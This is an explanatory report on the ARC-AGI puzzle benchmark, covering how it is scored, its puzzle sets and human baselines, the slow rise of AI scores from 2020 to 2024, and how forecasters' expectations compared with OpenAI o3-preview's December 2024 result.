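# OpenAI o3's score on ARC-AGI and the end of a slow-progress trend

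## What is ARC-AGI, and how is it scored?

ARC-AGI is a family of tests for artificial intelligence (AI). The original version consists of small puzzles in which the solver looks at a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. People can solve most of the puzzles without practice. Computer programs solved only a minority of them for most of the five years after its release, until a preview of OpenAI's o3 model solved about three quarters of one test set in December 2024. This history makes ARC-AGI a useful case for studying how well slow progress on a test predicts later progress.

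François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the puzzles alongside his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* and named them the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs contests on the puzzles and tests commercial models on them, and the benchmark became ARC-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely a machine with the breadth of human ability). The 2019 puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1 because there are two harder successors.

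### One puzzle, worked through

Each puzzle starts with a few demonstration pairs (3.3 on average), each made up of an input grid and its output grid. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, with a median of about 9 by 10, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver then gets one more input grid, occasionally two or three, and must work out the unstated rule from the demonstrations and produce the full output for each, including its height and width.

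Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than most real ones. The digit 0 stands for the black background and the other digits for colours.

```
              input        output

Example 1     0 2 0        0 0 0
              0 0 0        0 0 0
              0 0 0        0 2 0

Example 2     3 0 0        0 0 0
              0 0 4        0 0 0
              0 0 0        3 0 4

Test          6 0 0
              6 0 7          ?
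              0 0 0
```

Example 1 on its own fits several rules. The grid might have flipped upside down, or the coloured cell might have moved down two rows. Example 2 rules out both, because a flip would have left the 4 in the middle row, and the 4 moved down only one row. The remaining rule is that coloured cells fall to the bottom.

The test grid's left column holds two coloured cells, a case that neither example covers. If they fall like solid blocks, one lands on top of the other, and the output rows are 0 0 0, 6 0 0 and 6 0 7. If every cell goes to the bottom row, the two 6s merge and the middle row is empty. Both rules fit the examples. Most people would stack the cells without noticing that they had made a choice, because solid things do not pass through each other. A cautious solver would keep the other grid for a second attempt.

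Real puzzles are often about this simple in concept. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), most ARC-AGI-1 tasks can each be solved with a single transformation, such as "objects fall down".

An answer counts only if the size of the grid and the colour of every cell are right, so a 30 by 30 answer with 899 correct cells out of 900 scores zero. A random guess has almost no chance of being right, since even a 3 by 3 grid can be filled in a billion ways. Chollet's original design gave the solver three attempts per test grid, to allow for slightly ambiguous puzzles and slips of the hand. ARC Prize allows two. A system's score is the percentage of puzzles it solves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* mentions that some developers also track the share of correct cells, but that figure does not count towards the score.

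### What Chollet wanted to measure

AI researchers had long measured progress by skill at particular tasks, such as chess or video games. Chollet thought this was a mistake. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so their skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers' knowledge, or from more practice than any human could do. Chollet argued that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a given task, without showing anything about how it would handle a new one.

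He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks, taking into account the system's prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the task. If two systems start with similar knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar task, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. If they reach the same level with equal practice, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent.

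Chollet's formal definition of intelligence separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. For ARC, the intelligent system is whatever examines the demonstration pairs, and the skill program is the rule it infers, which then has to work on a grid not used to infer it. The learning he had in mind takes place within one puzzle, from about three examples. *PotARCin* (2026), a paper on whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer, also stresses that this learning does not mean long training beforehand.

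To make the comparison between people and machines fair, Chollet tried to fix what a solver may need to know in advance. He took the list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the assumptions humans are born with:

- objects hold together, persist, and affect each other by contact;
- some things act in pursuit of goals;
- small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted (the numbers in ARC stay below about ten);
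- space has basic geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, inside and outside.

The puzzles use no language, no pictures of real things and no learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet also tried to stop solvers from practising. Each puzzle has its own rule, and people made most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. Neither the system nor the people who built it should have seen the evaluation puzzles. This condition is hard to enforce, and much of the later argument about o3 depends on it.

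The percentage score leaves out efficiency, which is central to the definition. A program that solves half the puzzles in seconds on a laptop gets the same score as one that needs a data centre to do so. ARC Prize therefore limits hardware in its contest and caps the cost of a leaderboard run at $10,000. It conceded in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* that, without limits on computation, a brute-force search through combinations of simple grid operations could solve the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues later found that the entries to the 2020 contest, mostly variations on such a search, had collectively solved 49% of the hidden puzzles.

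*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at that class. Chollet himself called his claims about what a human-level ARC solver could do "highly speculative" and warned that the benchmark might have unintelligent shortcuts. These doubts limit what a high score proves about general intelligence, but they matter less when the scores are used to track progress, because the contest kept the same hidden puzzles from 2020 to 2024.

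### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the systems in this report are language models. A language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) that predicts the next fragment, or token, of a text. In pretraining, developers adjust those numbers by having the model predict text from an enormous corpus, much of it from the internet. The model can then continue any text, including a question that needs an answer.

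ARC puzzles suit this format, at least mechanically, because the files store each grid as rows of digits, much like the example above. The model receives the digits as text and must write out the digits of the answer. ARC Prize currently gives models no code execution or web search by default.

A model can write the answer grid straight away, or it can first write intermediate text, called a chain of thought. On the falling-cells puzzle, it might use this text to test a flip against Example 2, reject it and try another rule. Developers can improve these chains with reinforcement learning, a stage of training after pretraining. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes chains that ended in correct answers more likely.

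Test-time compute is the computation a system uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. It grows when the chain of thought gets longer, or when the operator draws several samples, meaning separate complete attempts at the same puzzle, and combines them into one answer. Companies charge for their models by the token, so more test-time compute raises the price per puzzle. ARC Prize calculates the cost of a run from those retail prices.

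### Four sets of puzzles

A score on ARC-AGI-1 means little until one knows which puzzles it refers to. There are four sets.

| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 400 | Anyone | Learning the format; easier |
| Public evaluation set | 400 | Anyone | Testing during development |
| Semi-private evaluation set | 100 | ARC Prize, and the servers of companies whose models it tests | Official scores for commercial models, since mid-2024 |
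| Private evaluation set | 100 | A few trusted people | Contests of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 |

ARC Prize has a semi-private set because models like o3 run only on their owners' servers, so testing them means sending the puzzles there. It requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, and accepts that some leakage over time is still possible. Contest entrants instead submit their programs to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, where the programs run on limited hardware with no internet connection. This prevents the private puzzles from being sent to outside servers, but it also excludes models that run only on a company's servers. The headline o3 score and the winning contest scores of the same year therefore come from two different sets of a hundred puzzles, with very different limits on computation.

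A program's ARC-AGI score can depend heavily on which set of puzzles is used. The program that won the 2020 contest solved 57.5% of a sample of 40 small training puzzles, 39% of the public evaluation set, 17% of the semi-private set and about 20% of the private set.

ARC Prize listed several possible reasons for the gaps it found between sets. Solutions to the public puzzles are on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and language models pretrain on GitHub data. Developers may tune their programs to puzzles they can look at. The sets may also differ in difficulty, because nobody calibrated them against each other. Pretraining cannot explain the 2020 winner's drop, because that program searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. That leaves tuning and difficulty. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet also fell, from 21% on the public evaluation set to 14%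 on the semi-private one. A 2024 method that had OpenAI's GPT-4o write and refine many candidate programs did not drop, scoring 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private one.

Scores also vary by chance. On a hundred puzzles, a system that would solve half of all such puzzles in the long run will often score five points above or below 50%, and occasionally ten. ARC Prize leaves room for such variation in outside submissions on ARC-AGI-1. It accepts a new score if the public and semi-private results are within ten percentage points of each other, and it expects the public one to be higher.

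Even the private set has leaked some information through its scores. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the four contests returned about 10,000 scores on the same hundred puzzles. Each score gave an entrant a small hint about what worked, and these hints add up over thousands of submissions.

### How well people do

The claim that ARC-AGI-1 is easy for people rests on several measurements that disagree. In 2019 Chollet reported that at least one of three high-IQ testers had solved each puzzle, which shows only that the puzzles are solvable. Later, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private evaluation set. Between them they solved every puzzle, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Two testers are a very small sample, and Chollet and colleagues associate scores above 97% with people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution.

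Two New York University studies tested ordinary people, whom they recruited and paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) gave 95 people ten puzzles each, drawn from 40 in the public training set with output grids no larger than 15 by 15. These puzzles were easy by the benchmark's standards, and participants solved 83.8% of them within three attempts.

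*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) extended human testing to all 800 public puzzles, with 1,729 participants. With two attempts, the number ARC Prize allows, people solved 72.6% of the training puzzles and 60.2% of the evaluation puzzles. A third attempt raised the figures to 76.2% and 64.2%. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution, usually out of only about ten who tried.

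The crowd figures have their own weaknesses. About a quarter of the participants working on the evaluation set left before finishing their five puzzles. The two-attempt average on that set could be anywhere from 52% to 65%, depending on whether they would have failed or solved the rest. Participants also learned after each attempt whether it was wrong, which helps on the next one. They earned about ten dollars for half an hour of work, so some may not have tried very hard.

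ARC Prize set the threshold for its grand prize at 85% on the private evaluation set, and much of the discussion came to treat that number as the human level. It is close to the 83.8% from the small training puzzles. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and the developer of the GPT-4o method, pointed out in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that the reported human figure of 85% was for the training puzzles, and that no human baseline then existed for the harder public evaluation set. LeGris and colleagues later measured one, and it was about 25 points lower.

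A program that solved 75% of the evaluation puzzles would score well above the average paid volunteer, below the prize threshold and far below the two careful testers. Nobody has measured ordinary people on the semi-private or private puzzles under consistent conditions, so any claim about "human level" on those sets is extrapolated from the public ones.

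## How slowly did scores rise before December 2024?

Scores rose slowly for two kinds of system. Language models that received a puzzle as text and wrote out an answer went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in mid-2024. Programs designed for ARC went from 20% in 2020 to 33% in 2023, and then to 55.5% in November 2024.

In the table, "prompted" means the model got one plain request and no further help. "Purpose-built" covers any system with extra machinery inside or around the model. ARC Prize published all the scores except the one for summer 2024, which comes from computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's essay *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*.

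| Date | System | Kind | Puzzle set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Prompted | Not stated | 0% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Prompted | Not stated | near 0% |
| Mid-2024 | Gemini 1.5 | Prompted | Semi-private | 4.5% |
| Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | Prompted | Semi-private | 5% |
| Mid-2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | Semi-private | 14% |
| Sept 2024 | o1-mini | Prompted | Semi-private | 9.5% |
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview | Prompted | Semi-private | 18% |
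| Dec 2024 | o1, low / medium / high setting | Prompted | Semi-private | 20.5% / 31% / 35% |
| 2020 | icecuber | Purpose-built | Private | 20% |
| 2023 | MindsAI | Purpose-built | Private | 33% |
| Mid-2024 | Greenblatt, using GPT-4o | Purpose-built | Semi-private | 43% |
| Summer 2024 | MindsAI | Purpose-built | Private | 43% |
| Nov 2024 | The ARChitects | Purpose-built | Private | 53.5% |
| Nov 2024 | MindsAI | Purpose-built | Private | 55.5% |
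| Late 2024 | MIT and Cornell | Purpose-built | Semi-private | 47.5% |
| Late 2024 | Berman, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Purpose-built | Semi-private | 53.6% |

Two of these programs, the 2020 winner and the 2024 entry from a team called the ARChitects, have scores on both hidden sets. The ARChitects' program scored 53.5% on the private set and 56% on the semi-private set. Each program's two scores differ by about three points, which could be due to chance, so a rough comparison across the two sets is reasonable.

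A week after the million-dollar contest launched in June 2024, the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris announced that Greenblatt had reached 51%, against a previous best of 34%. But the 51% came from a sample of public puzzles and the 34% from the private set, according to Mitchell.

Some of the recorded scores are uncertain. ARC Prize gives 33% for MindsAI's 2023 result, while other accounts give 34%. Both figures contradict the claim in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) that performance stayed below 20% until 2024. GPT-3's score of zero is also uncertain, because the semi-private set did not exist in 2020 and ARC Prize does not say which puzzles GPT-3 failed. According to the literature review in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025), GPT-3 scored 20% on the easy public training set when researchers first translated the grids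 into verbal descriptions.

### Language models on their own

ARC Prize gave each model the same prompt, first used on GPT-4o, to measure the model rather than skill at writing prompts. It marked these baselines, up to o1-preview, as single-attempt scores. Contest entries had two attempts per test grid, which may explain a small part of the gap between the two series.

*Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) tested models on 100 ARC puzzles. GPT-4o did best of the prompted models but still did poorly, and it did better with grids as text than as pictures. Fine-tuning, or further training, on ARC puzzles improved the models it was tried on, but they still scored below 10%.

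The first notable gain came from OpenAI's o1 models, which OpenAI trained to write long chains of thought before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) found that o1-preview matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public set, at 21%, and scored four points higher on the semi-private set. However, o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, compared with 0.3 minutes for Claude.

OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, with a setting for how long the model reasons. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports scores that rise with that setting. At low, o1 wrote about 7,000 tokens per puzzle, cost $0.43 and solved 20.5%. At medium, it wrote 13,000 tokens, cost $0.79 and solved 31%. At high, it wrote 22,000 tokens, cost $1.31 and solved 35%, about the same as the best purpose-built program a year earlier. Scores for prompted models had therefore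 risen from 5% to 35% in roughly half a year, but the 35% came from a model released only 15 days before the o3 announcement.

### Searching for a program

The 2020 winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as icecuber, used brute-force program search. His program starts with a set of small hand-written functions that each change a piece of a grid, for instance by cropping or rotating it. It applies the functions to a demonstration's input, then applies them again to the results, building a branching network of possible transformations. When a path through the network reproduces the demonstration outputs, the program runs the same path on the test grid.

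This works because a wrong program will rarely reproduce two or three whole example grids cell for cell, so the search can reject nearly all bad candidates without knowing the answer. But the number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length. With a stock of 100 functions, there are 100 one-step programs, 10,000 two-step programs and a million three-step programs, so short rules are easy to find and long ones are out of reach. For the falling-cells puzzle, the search would succeed at once if the stock held a function for dropping cells to the bottom, and might never succeed without one.

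Language models could generate candidates without that growth, since a model trained on a lot of code can propose a plausible program for a given puzzle. Greenblatt's method, as Mitchell describes it, began with a prompt of about 30,000 tokens that showed GPT-4o each grid in several formats, along with hand-written examples of careful reasoning. GPT-4o then wrote about 5,000 Python programs for one puzzle. The method kept the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o where their outputs differed from the correct ones, and asked for revisions, which produced about 3,000 more programs. It then chose the answer by a vote among the programs that fitted the demonstrations.

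Greenblatt also found that each doubling of the number of programs added roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy. ARC Prize said his 43% run used 2,048 programs per puzzle and estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million per puzzle. If beating it means reaching the 85% prize threshold, that estimate implies a gain of a little under three points per doubling.

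Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, scored higher with fewer programs. His system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python functions, scored each one against the demonstrations, and gave the best ones back to the model as starting points for new variations. It kept some variety among the survivors so that the search would not settle too early on one wrong idea. With at most 500 functions per puzzle, it scored 53.6%, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), while the same model had scored 14% when answering directly. Berman wrote in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5 with Evolutionary Test-time Compute* that he asked for functions instead of grids because a computer can run a function on the demonstrations to check whether it is right, but can't check a finished grid that way.

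Mitchell doubted that scores from searches like Greenblatt's measure the kind of intelligence Chollet had in mind. She compared these searches to chess programs, which look ahead through huge numbers of positions, while good human players recognize the kind of position they are in and search very little. In her view, the better someone is at abstraction, the less they need to search. Her objection is to treating the scores as a measure of intelligence, and it doesn't change how well machines did on the test.

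### Retraining on the puzzle itself

MindsAI, the team that led the contests in 2023 and 2024, relied on test-time training, which means briefly retraining the model on each new puzzle before it answers. A puzzle has only about three examples, far too few to train on. Cole and Osman, who led the team's work, describe how they got more examples.

In the falling-cells puzzle, which has two demonstrations, the system sets Example 2 aside and treats it as the test. This gives it a smaller puzzle with a known answer to train on. It then makes many altered copies by swapping the colours, rotating or mirroring all the grids, and shuffling the order of the demonstrations. A copy rotated by 90 degrees is still a valid puzzle because the cells consistently fall sideways. After a short round of training on these copies, the model attempts the real test grid.

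It also attempts that grid several times in different orientations, then turns each answer back the right way up and submits the most common one. Cole and Osman reason that a puzzle has many possible wrong answers but only one right one, so the wrong answers vary while the right ones repeat.

Their main model, already trained on many artificial ARC-style puzzles, solved 5% of the private set when it answered directly. Voting across orientations raised the score to 13%, and adding test-time training raised it to 39%. All of this ran within two hours on one graphics chip. A larger model, trained on about a tenth as many ARC puzzles, scored higher when answering directly (10%) but lower with the full procedure (26%).

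The team reported these figures itself, and it claimed 58% for the finished 2024 system, which officially scored 55.5% in the contest. The 5% matches GPT-4o's score on the semi-private set, even though Cole and Osman's model had trained extensively on puzzles of this type. Knowing the format was not enough, and most of the gain came from what the system did after it had seen the puzzle.

The ARChitects also used test-time training. They scored 53.5% and won the 2024 first prize because MindsAI chose not to publish its code. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek et al., 2024) applied the method to a model with 8 billion parameters. ARC Prize reports that test-time training made the model six times as accurate as fine-tuning alone did, and that the model reached 53% on the public evaluation set.

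Researchers at Cornell had compared models that write a program with models that write the answer grid directly. Even with the same architecture and training data, the two kinds solved different puzzles, so the Cornell and MIT groups combined their systems and trained on 400,000 artificial puzzles. The combined system scored 62.8% on the public evaluation set but 47.5% on the semi-private one, so the public score again overstated the method's performance.

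### Signs of a break

The 2020 results already showed that the private set was easier than the winning score of 20% suggested. The top two entries combined solved 31% of it, and all the entries together solved 49%, by Chollet and colleagues' count. No single program could have scored 49%, since nobody knew in advance which entry to trust on which puzzle, and a count across so many submissions includes some lucky answers. But because the entries mostly shared one method, roughly half the benchmark was already within reach of 2020 techniques if someone could combine the programs. A gap between single and combined entries remained in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a large ensemble of low-compute contest programs scored 81% on the private set, when the best single entry had 55.5%.

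Contest scores were also rising faster over time. The best score rose 13 points in the three years from 2020 to 2023, then more than 22 points in the five months of the 2024 contest. This was partly because more people were trying. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 in prizes, the next two offered $100,000 each, and the 2024 one offered $1.1 million. ARC Prize (2024) reported 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries that year, and at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their plans to work on the puzzles. According to Mitchell, most people in AI had barely heard of the benchmark before then.

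More computation also contributed. Mitchell attributed MindsAI's rise from 34% to 43% over several months largely to generating more examples and training on them for longer.

The ARChitects' program scored slightly higher on the semi-private puzzles, which were new to the contest in 2024, than on the private ones. This is evidence against attributing the 2024 gains to reuse of the private puzzles, on which contestants had by then received thousands of scores.

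### The makers' explanation

Chollet and colleagues illustrate the stall by comparing the best ARC-AGI scores, which hovered around 34% between 2020 and early 2024, with the growth of base language models, which developers scaled up by a factor of more than 10,000 over the same period. This comparison mixes the two series, because the 34% belongs to MindsAI, whose model was small enough to retrain on a single chip. None of the giant models came near that score. The prompted series shows the stall better, since the same scaling took language models from 0% to about 5%.

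In ARC Prize's o3 announcement, Chollet explained the slow progress by comparing a language model to a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. The model responds to a prompt by finding the program that fits it best and applying it. Pretraining on more text enlarges the store, but the rule of a new ARC puzzle is not in it, so the model has to combine stored programs into something new while answering. The models of 2020 to early 2024 could not do this, so making them bigger hardly helped. Vahdati and colleagues, who surveyed 82 approaches to the benchmark, likewise attribute the later rise to computation at test time rather than larger pretraining runs.

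The before-and-after results fit this account well. Berman's search raised Claude's score from 14% to 53.6% without changing the model, and MindsAI's procedure raised a model's score from 5% to 39%.

The flat scores also fit the possibility that models were often nearly right. Cole and Osman observed that a model can identify the correct rule and still get a cell or two wrong, and that test-time training and voting fix such errors. Because a nearly correct answer earns no credit, models may have improved during some of the flat stretch without scoring higher.

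Pretraining helped more than the 10,000-fold comparison implies. In the tests on 100 puzzles, *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* found that larger models consistently beat smaller ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 14% by answering directly. Berman's and Greenblatt's searches also needed a model that could write working Python, which models learn largely from training on code. Scaling had probably already produced some gains that showed up in the scores only when somebody built a search around the model.

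## What did the benchmark's makers and forecasters expect?

Most predictions recorded in 2024 put a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-1 at least a year away. But on 20 December 2024, ARC Prize reported that o3-preview had solved 75.7% of the semi-private set at a cost low enough to qualify for the public leaderboard, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. On the public evaluation set, it scored 82.8% and 91.5% at the same two settings.

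Some forecasters got the date wrong. Others expected a different kind of system, and a forecaster could make either mistake without the other. Still others bet on a question that turned out to measure something other than how well machines could solve the puzzles.

### When it would happen

The makers set out their expectations most fully in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, published on 11 June 2024, the day the million-dollar contest opened. Patel asked Chollet why the biggest language model of the following year would not solve the benchmark, and what he would conclude if one reached 80%. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that this would happen within a year. He gave no probability, but allowed that it might happen, for instance if somebody trained a model on millions of similar puzzles.

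The forecast covered the year to June 2025. With about six months left, o3 had already passed 80%, scoring 87.5%, and 82.8% on the public set at the cheaper setting. The cheaper setting scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, but coming within five points of 80% halfway through the year still counts against the forecast.

Chollet had also told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases in which a model adapted on the spot to a task unlike anything in its training data. He applied that standard in the o3 announcement, where he described the model as able to adapt to tasks it had never encountered and called it a genuine breakthrough. Patel had also asked whether reaching 80% within a year would put the field on track for AGI. Chollet answered "quite possibly", and said he would want a model whose training had not tried to anticipate the test puzzles. In December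 he wrote that o3 was not yet AGI, which is compatible with that answer.

Knoop did not think anyone would win the grand prize in 2024, and he expected ARC to take years to solve. He quoted a line from a statistician at Zapier, the software company he co-founded: "the longer it takes, the longer it takes." By that rule, the longer a problem has gone unsolved, the longer one should expect it to last. ARC had gone unsolved for four and a half years, so one would expect several more. The organisers accordingly planned a contest every year, with a break each winter for entrants to share their methods.

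Knoop was right about the prize, which nobody claimed in 2024. ARC Prize (2025) reported that it also went unclaimed in 2025, when the contest used the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But he was wrong about the original puzzles, because o3-preview scored above 85% on a hidden set of them within about six months.

Patel, who said he was playing devil's advocate, argued that ARC might follow the course of earlier benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MATH, a set of competition problems. He said their creators had meant them as tests of AGI only a few years before, and that models had since saturated both. Scores on such tests tended to rise slowly through 5%, 10% and 30% as developers added computation, and then rise sharply.

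His explanation was that a percentage score hides early progress. A model that solves a given problem once in a thousand attempts and one that solves it once in a hundred both score about zero. Another tenfold gain brings the score to 10%, and the one after that takes it most of the way to 100%. If models improve steadily in this way, their scores will look flat for a long time and then rise very fast. As evidence, he cited a chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which plotted success on coding problems on a logarithmic scale for this reason.

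The scores of OpenAI's models then followed roughly that course, rising from GPT-4o's 5% in mid-2024 to o3-preview's 75.7% in December. But Patel had given no date, and he was describing what happens as developers add computation from one model to the next, whereas these gains came with models that OpenAI had trained to reason at length.

Some optimists had overestimated what language models could already do. A couple of nights before the interview, Patel showed a puzzle to friends who were experienced machine-learning researchers. They told him that a language model could of course solve it, but when they pasted a screenshot into ChatGPT, it missed the pattern.

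Metaculus, a website that pools individual forecasts, opened the question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* on 24 July 2024. It drew four forecasters, whose median date was 8 July 2026 and who gave a 25% chance of this happening before 27 June 2025. The question resolved as 20 December 2024, half a year before the earlier date and a year and a half before the median. Four people are too few to represent forecasters in general.

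Greenblatt made the most explicit forecasts. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, posted a week after the contest opened, he gave probabilities for two scenarios on the public evaluation set. The lower bar was the score of a typical untrained Mechanical Turk worker, which he guessed was around 70%. LeGris and colleagues later measured that score at 60.2% with two attempts.

| Scenario | Beats typical crowd workers | Reaches 85% |
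|---|---|---|
| Three top engineers fine-tune GPT-4o for a year with $10 million of computation, and the result costs under $100 per puzzle to run | 70% | 35% |
| A next-generation model with much better vision runs Greenblatt's method nearly unchanged | 60% | 30% |

Nobody ran either experiment as he described it, so there is no result to score these percentages against. The o3 result resembles the first scenario because a well-funded team trained a language model further and beat both thresholds on the same 400 puzzles. But ARC Prize did not report which base model OpenAI used or what the training cost, and whether the cheaper setting met the $100 limit depends on the price assumed for o3.

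Greenblatt also gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models would substantially improve performance on ARC-AGI, which came true if o3 counts as that generation. He wrote that progress had not stalled and that he expected ARC-AGI to be one of many benchmarks that "just gets solved by scale", meaning larger models with the right tools, prompts and surrounding software. Of the named people who made predictions that June, he was the closest on timing.

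### What kind of system would do it

Chollet doubted the date because of what he thought language models lacked. In the interview he compared two ways for a machine to learn a rule. Deep learning adjusts one large, smooth function in many small steps, with clear feedback on which way to go at each step, but it needs a great many examples. Program search can find a rule from one or two examples, but the number of combinations to try soon becomes too large. He expected the system that solved ARC to be mostly a program search, with neural networks to suggest the next step and judge whether to continue or go back.

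Patel told Chollet that some of his friends expected AGI within a couple of years. They agreed that bigger models alone would not be enough, but thought a large pretrained model already held most of the knowledge it needed. They considered it fairly straightforward for developers to teach the model to use that knowledge deliberately through reinforcement learning. Chollet replied that this was the hard and unobvious part, and that enlarging the model's memory was easy.

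They also disagreed about whether better vision would raise scores. Patel suggested that models trained on images from the start might do much better on ARC within a year. Chollet doubted it, because the grids are small, use only ten symbols and convert easily to text. Greenblatt thought vision mattered more. He found that GPT-4o could not reliably read cell colours from pictures of grids larger than 12 by 12, and he listed this among the main limits on his method. Chollet's view has held up better. ARC Prize gives models the puzzles as rows of digits in its tests, so the rise in late 2024 did not depend on better vision.

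Greenblatt thought his result already contradicted Chollet's claim that language models do not learn anything while answering. He argued in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that three statements cannot all be true: that scoring 50% takes at least a little learning on each puzzle, that picking the best of about 6,000 programs is not itself that learning, and that language models never learn while answering. He rejected the third. Picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would solve nothing, so GPT-4o's programs must already have been close to the right rule, which it could only have got from the examples in front of it. Chollet could have rejected the second statement instead, though Greenblatt thought that would be unreasonable.

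On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning on chains of thought, much as Patel's friends had described. In an analysis published the next day, ARC Prize accepted that working through intermediate steps helps a model handle new problems. It noted that accuracy on a mathematics contest rose by roughly equal amounts each time OpenAI multiplied the computation by the same factor, and that OpenAI had set o1-preview's computation at one point on that curve.

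ARC Prize then made a pessimistic forecast. It explained o1's strong results on hard mathematics and programming contests, and its modest results on ARC, by saying that o1 had gone from memorising answers to memorising patterns of reasoning. Such models would therefore improve on problems that call for familiar kinds of reasoning, but they would "still struggle to crack problems" that need new reasoning on the spot. Less than three months later, the full o1 scored 35% at its high setting, and o3-preview followed. The September evidence had been equally consistent with another explanation, that o1-preview was an early model of its kind and its users could not let it reason for longer. ARC Prize also made a smaller prediction in the same post, that charts of accuracy against test-time compute would become common, and they did in its own reports.

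The post also estimated that solving ARC-AGI by brute force would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, and concluded that this ruled out the approach on practical grounds alone. Chollet and colleagues repeated the estimate, for a score of 85%, in their technical report on the 2024 contest, published in early December. The figure was extrapolated from Greenblatt's curve. Greenblatt had done a similar calculation himself, estimating that his full method would need about 2 million samples per puzzle to reach 70%, though he called one of his assumptions dubious.

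His other measurements show how much such an estimate depends on the method. He estimated that reaching 50% would have taken 1.5 million samples per puzzle with his first prompt and 100,000 with his best single prompt. After six days of work, his finished method, which used several prompts and a revision step, reached 50% with about 8,000 samples, nearly 200 times fewer than the first prompt would have needed. The estimate of 100 million applied only to one model and a fixed method. The expensive o3 setting scored 87.5% with 1,024 samples per puzzle, although each sample was a long chain of thought that used far more computation than one short program.

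Chollet and colleagues also predicted in the technical report that the most capable models would all use some form of test-time search within 12 to 24 months. About two weeks later, Chollet described o3 as searching through possible chains of thought, guided by a language model. He said he was speculating about how it worked, so this only weakly confirms the prediction.

He also listed two differences between o3 and the hybrid he had proposed. o3's "programs" were instructions in ordinary language, which can't be checked by running them on the examples, so another model would have to judge them. And in his account, o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, whereas a system like DeepMind's AlphaZero can learn a board game by itself.

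Chollet was right that pretraining larger models would not be enough and that models also needed to do work while answering. As far as outsiders can tell, he was wrong to expect that this work would need an explicit program search assisted by neural networks. Patel's friends had come closer to what OpenAI said it had done, though it is harder to judge whether they were right to call it straightforward. Chollet pointed out in ARC Prize's announcement that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted at similar research in June 2023, a year and a half earlier.

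A small market on Manifold, where people bet play money and the price of a bet serves as a probability, also shows how hard it was to name the mechanism. *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by an LLM?* had 31 traders and stood at 35%. Its creator allowed ordinary sampling and chains of thought but ruled out systems that add heavy computation around the model, such as tree search, in which a program explores branching sequences of steps. When a trader asked, the creator said that a model that used search only in training would count. Under these rules, whether a model like o3 qualified depended on whether it searched while answering, and in December 2024 only OpenAI knew that.

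### What counted as 85%

At launch, ARC Prize presented 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation set, but the figure came from the easier training set. ARC Prize (2024) corrected this a day later. It had considered goals as high as 95% to 100%, and it called the 85% target "somewhat arbitrary".

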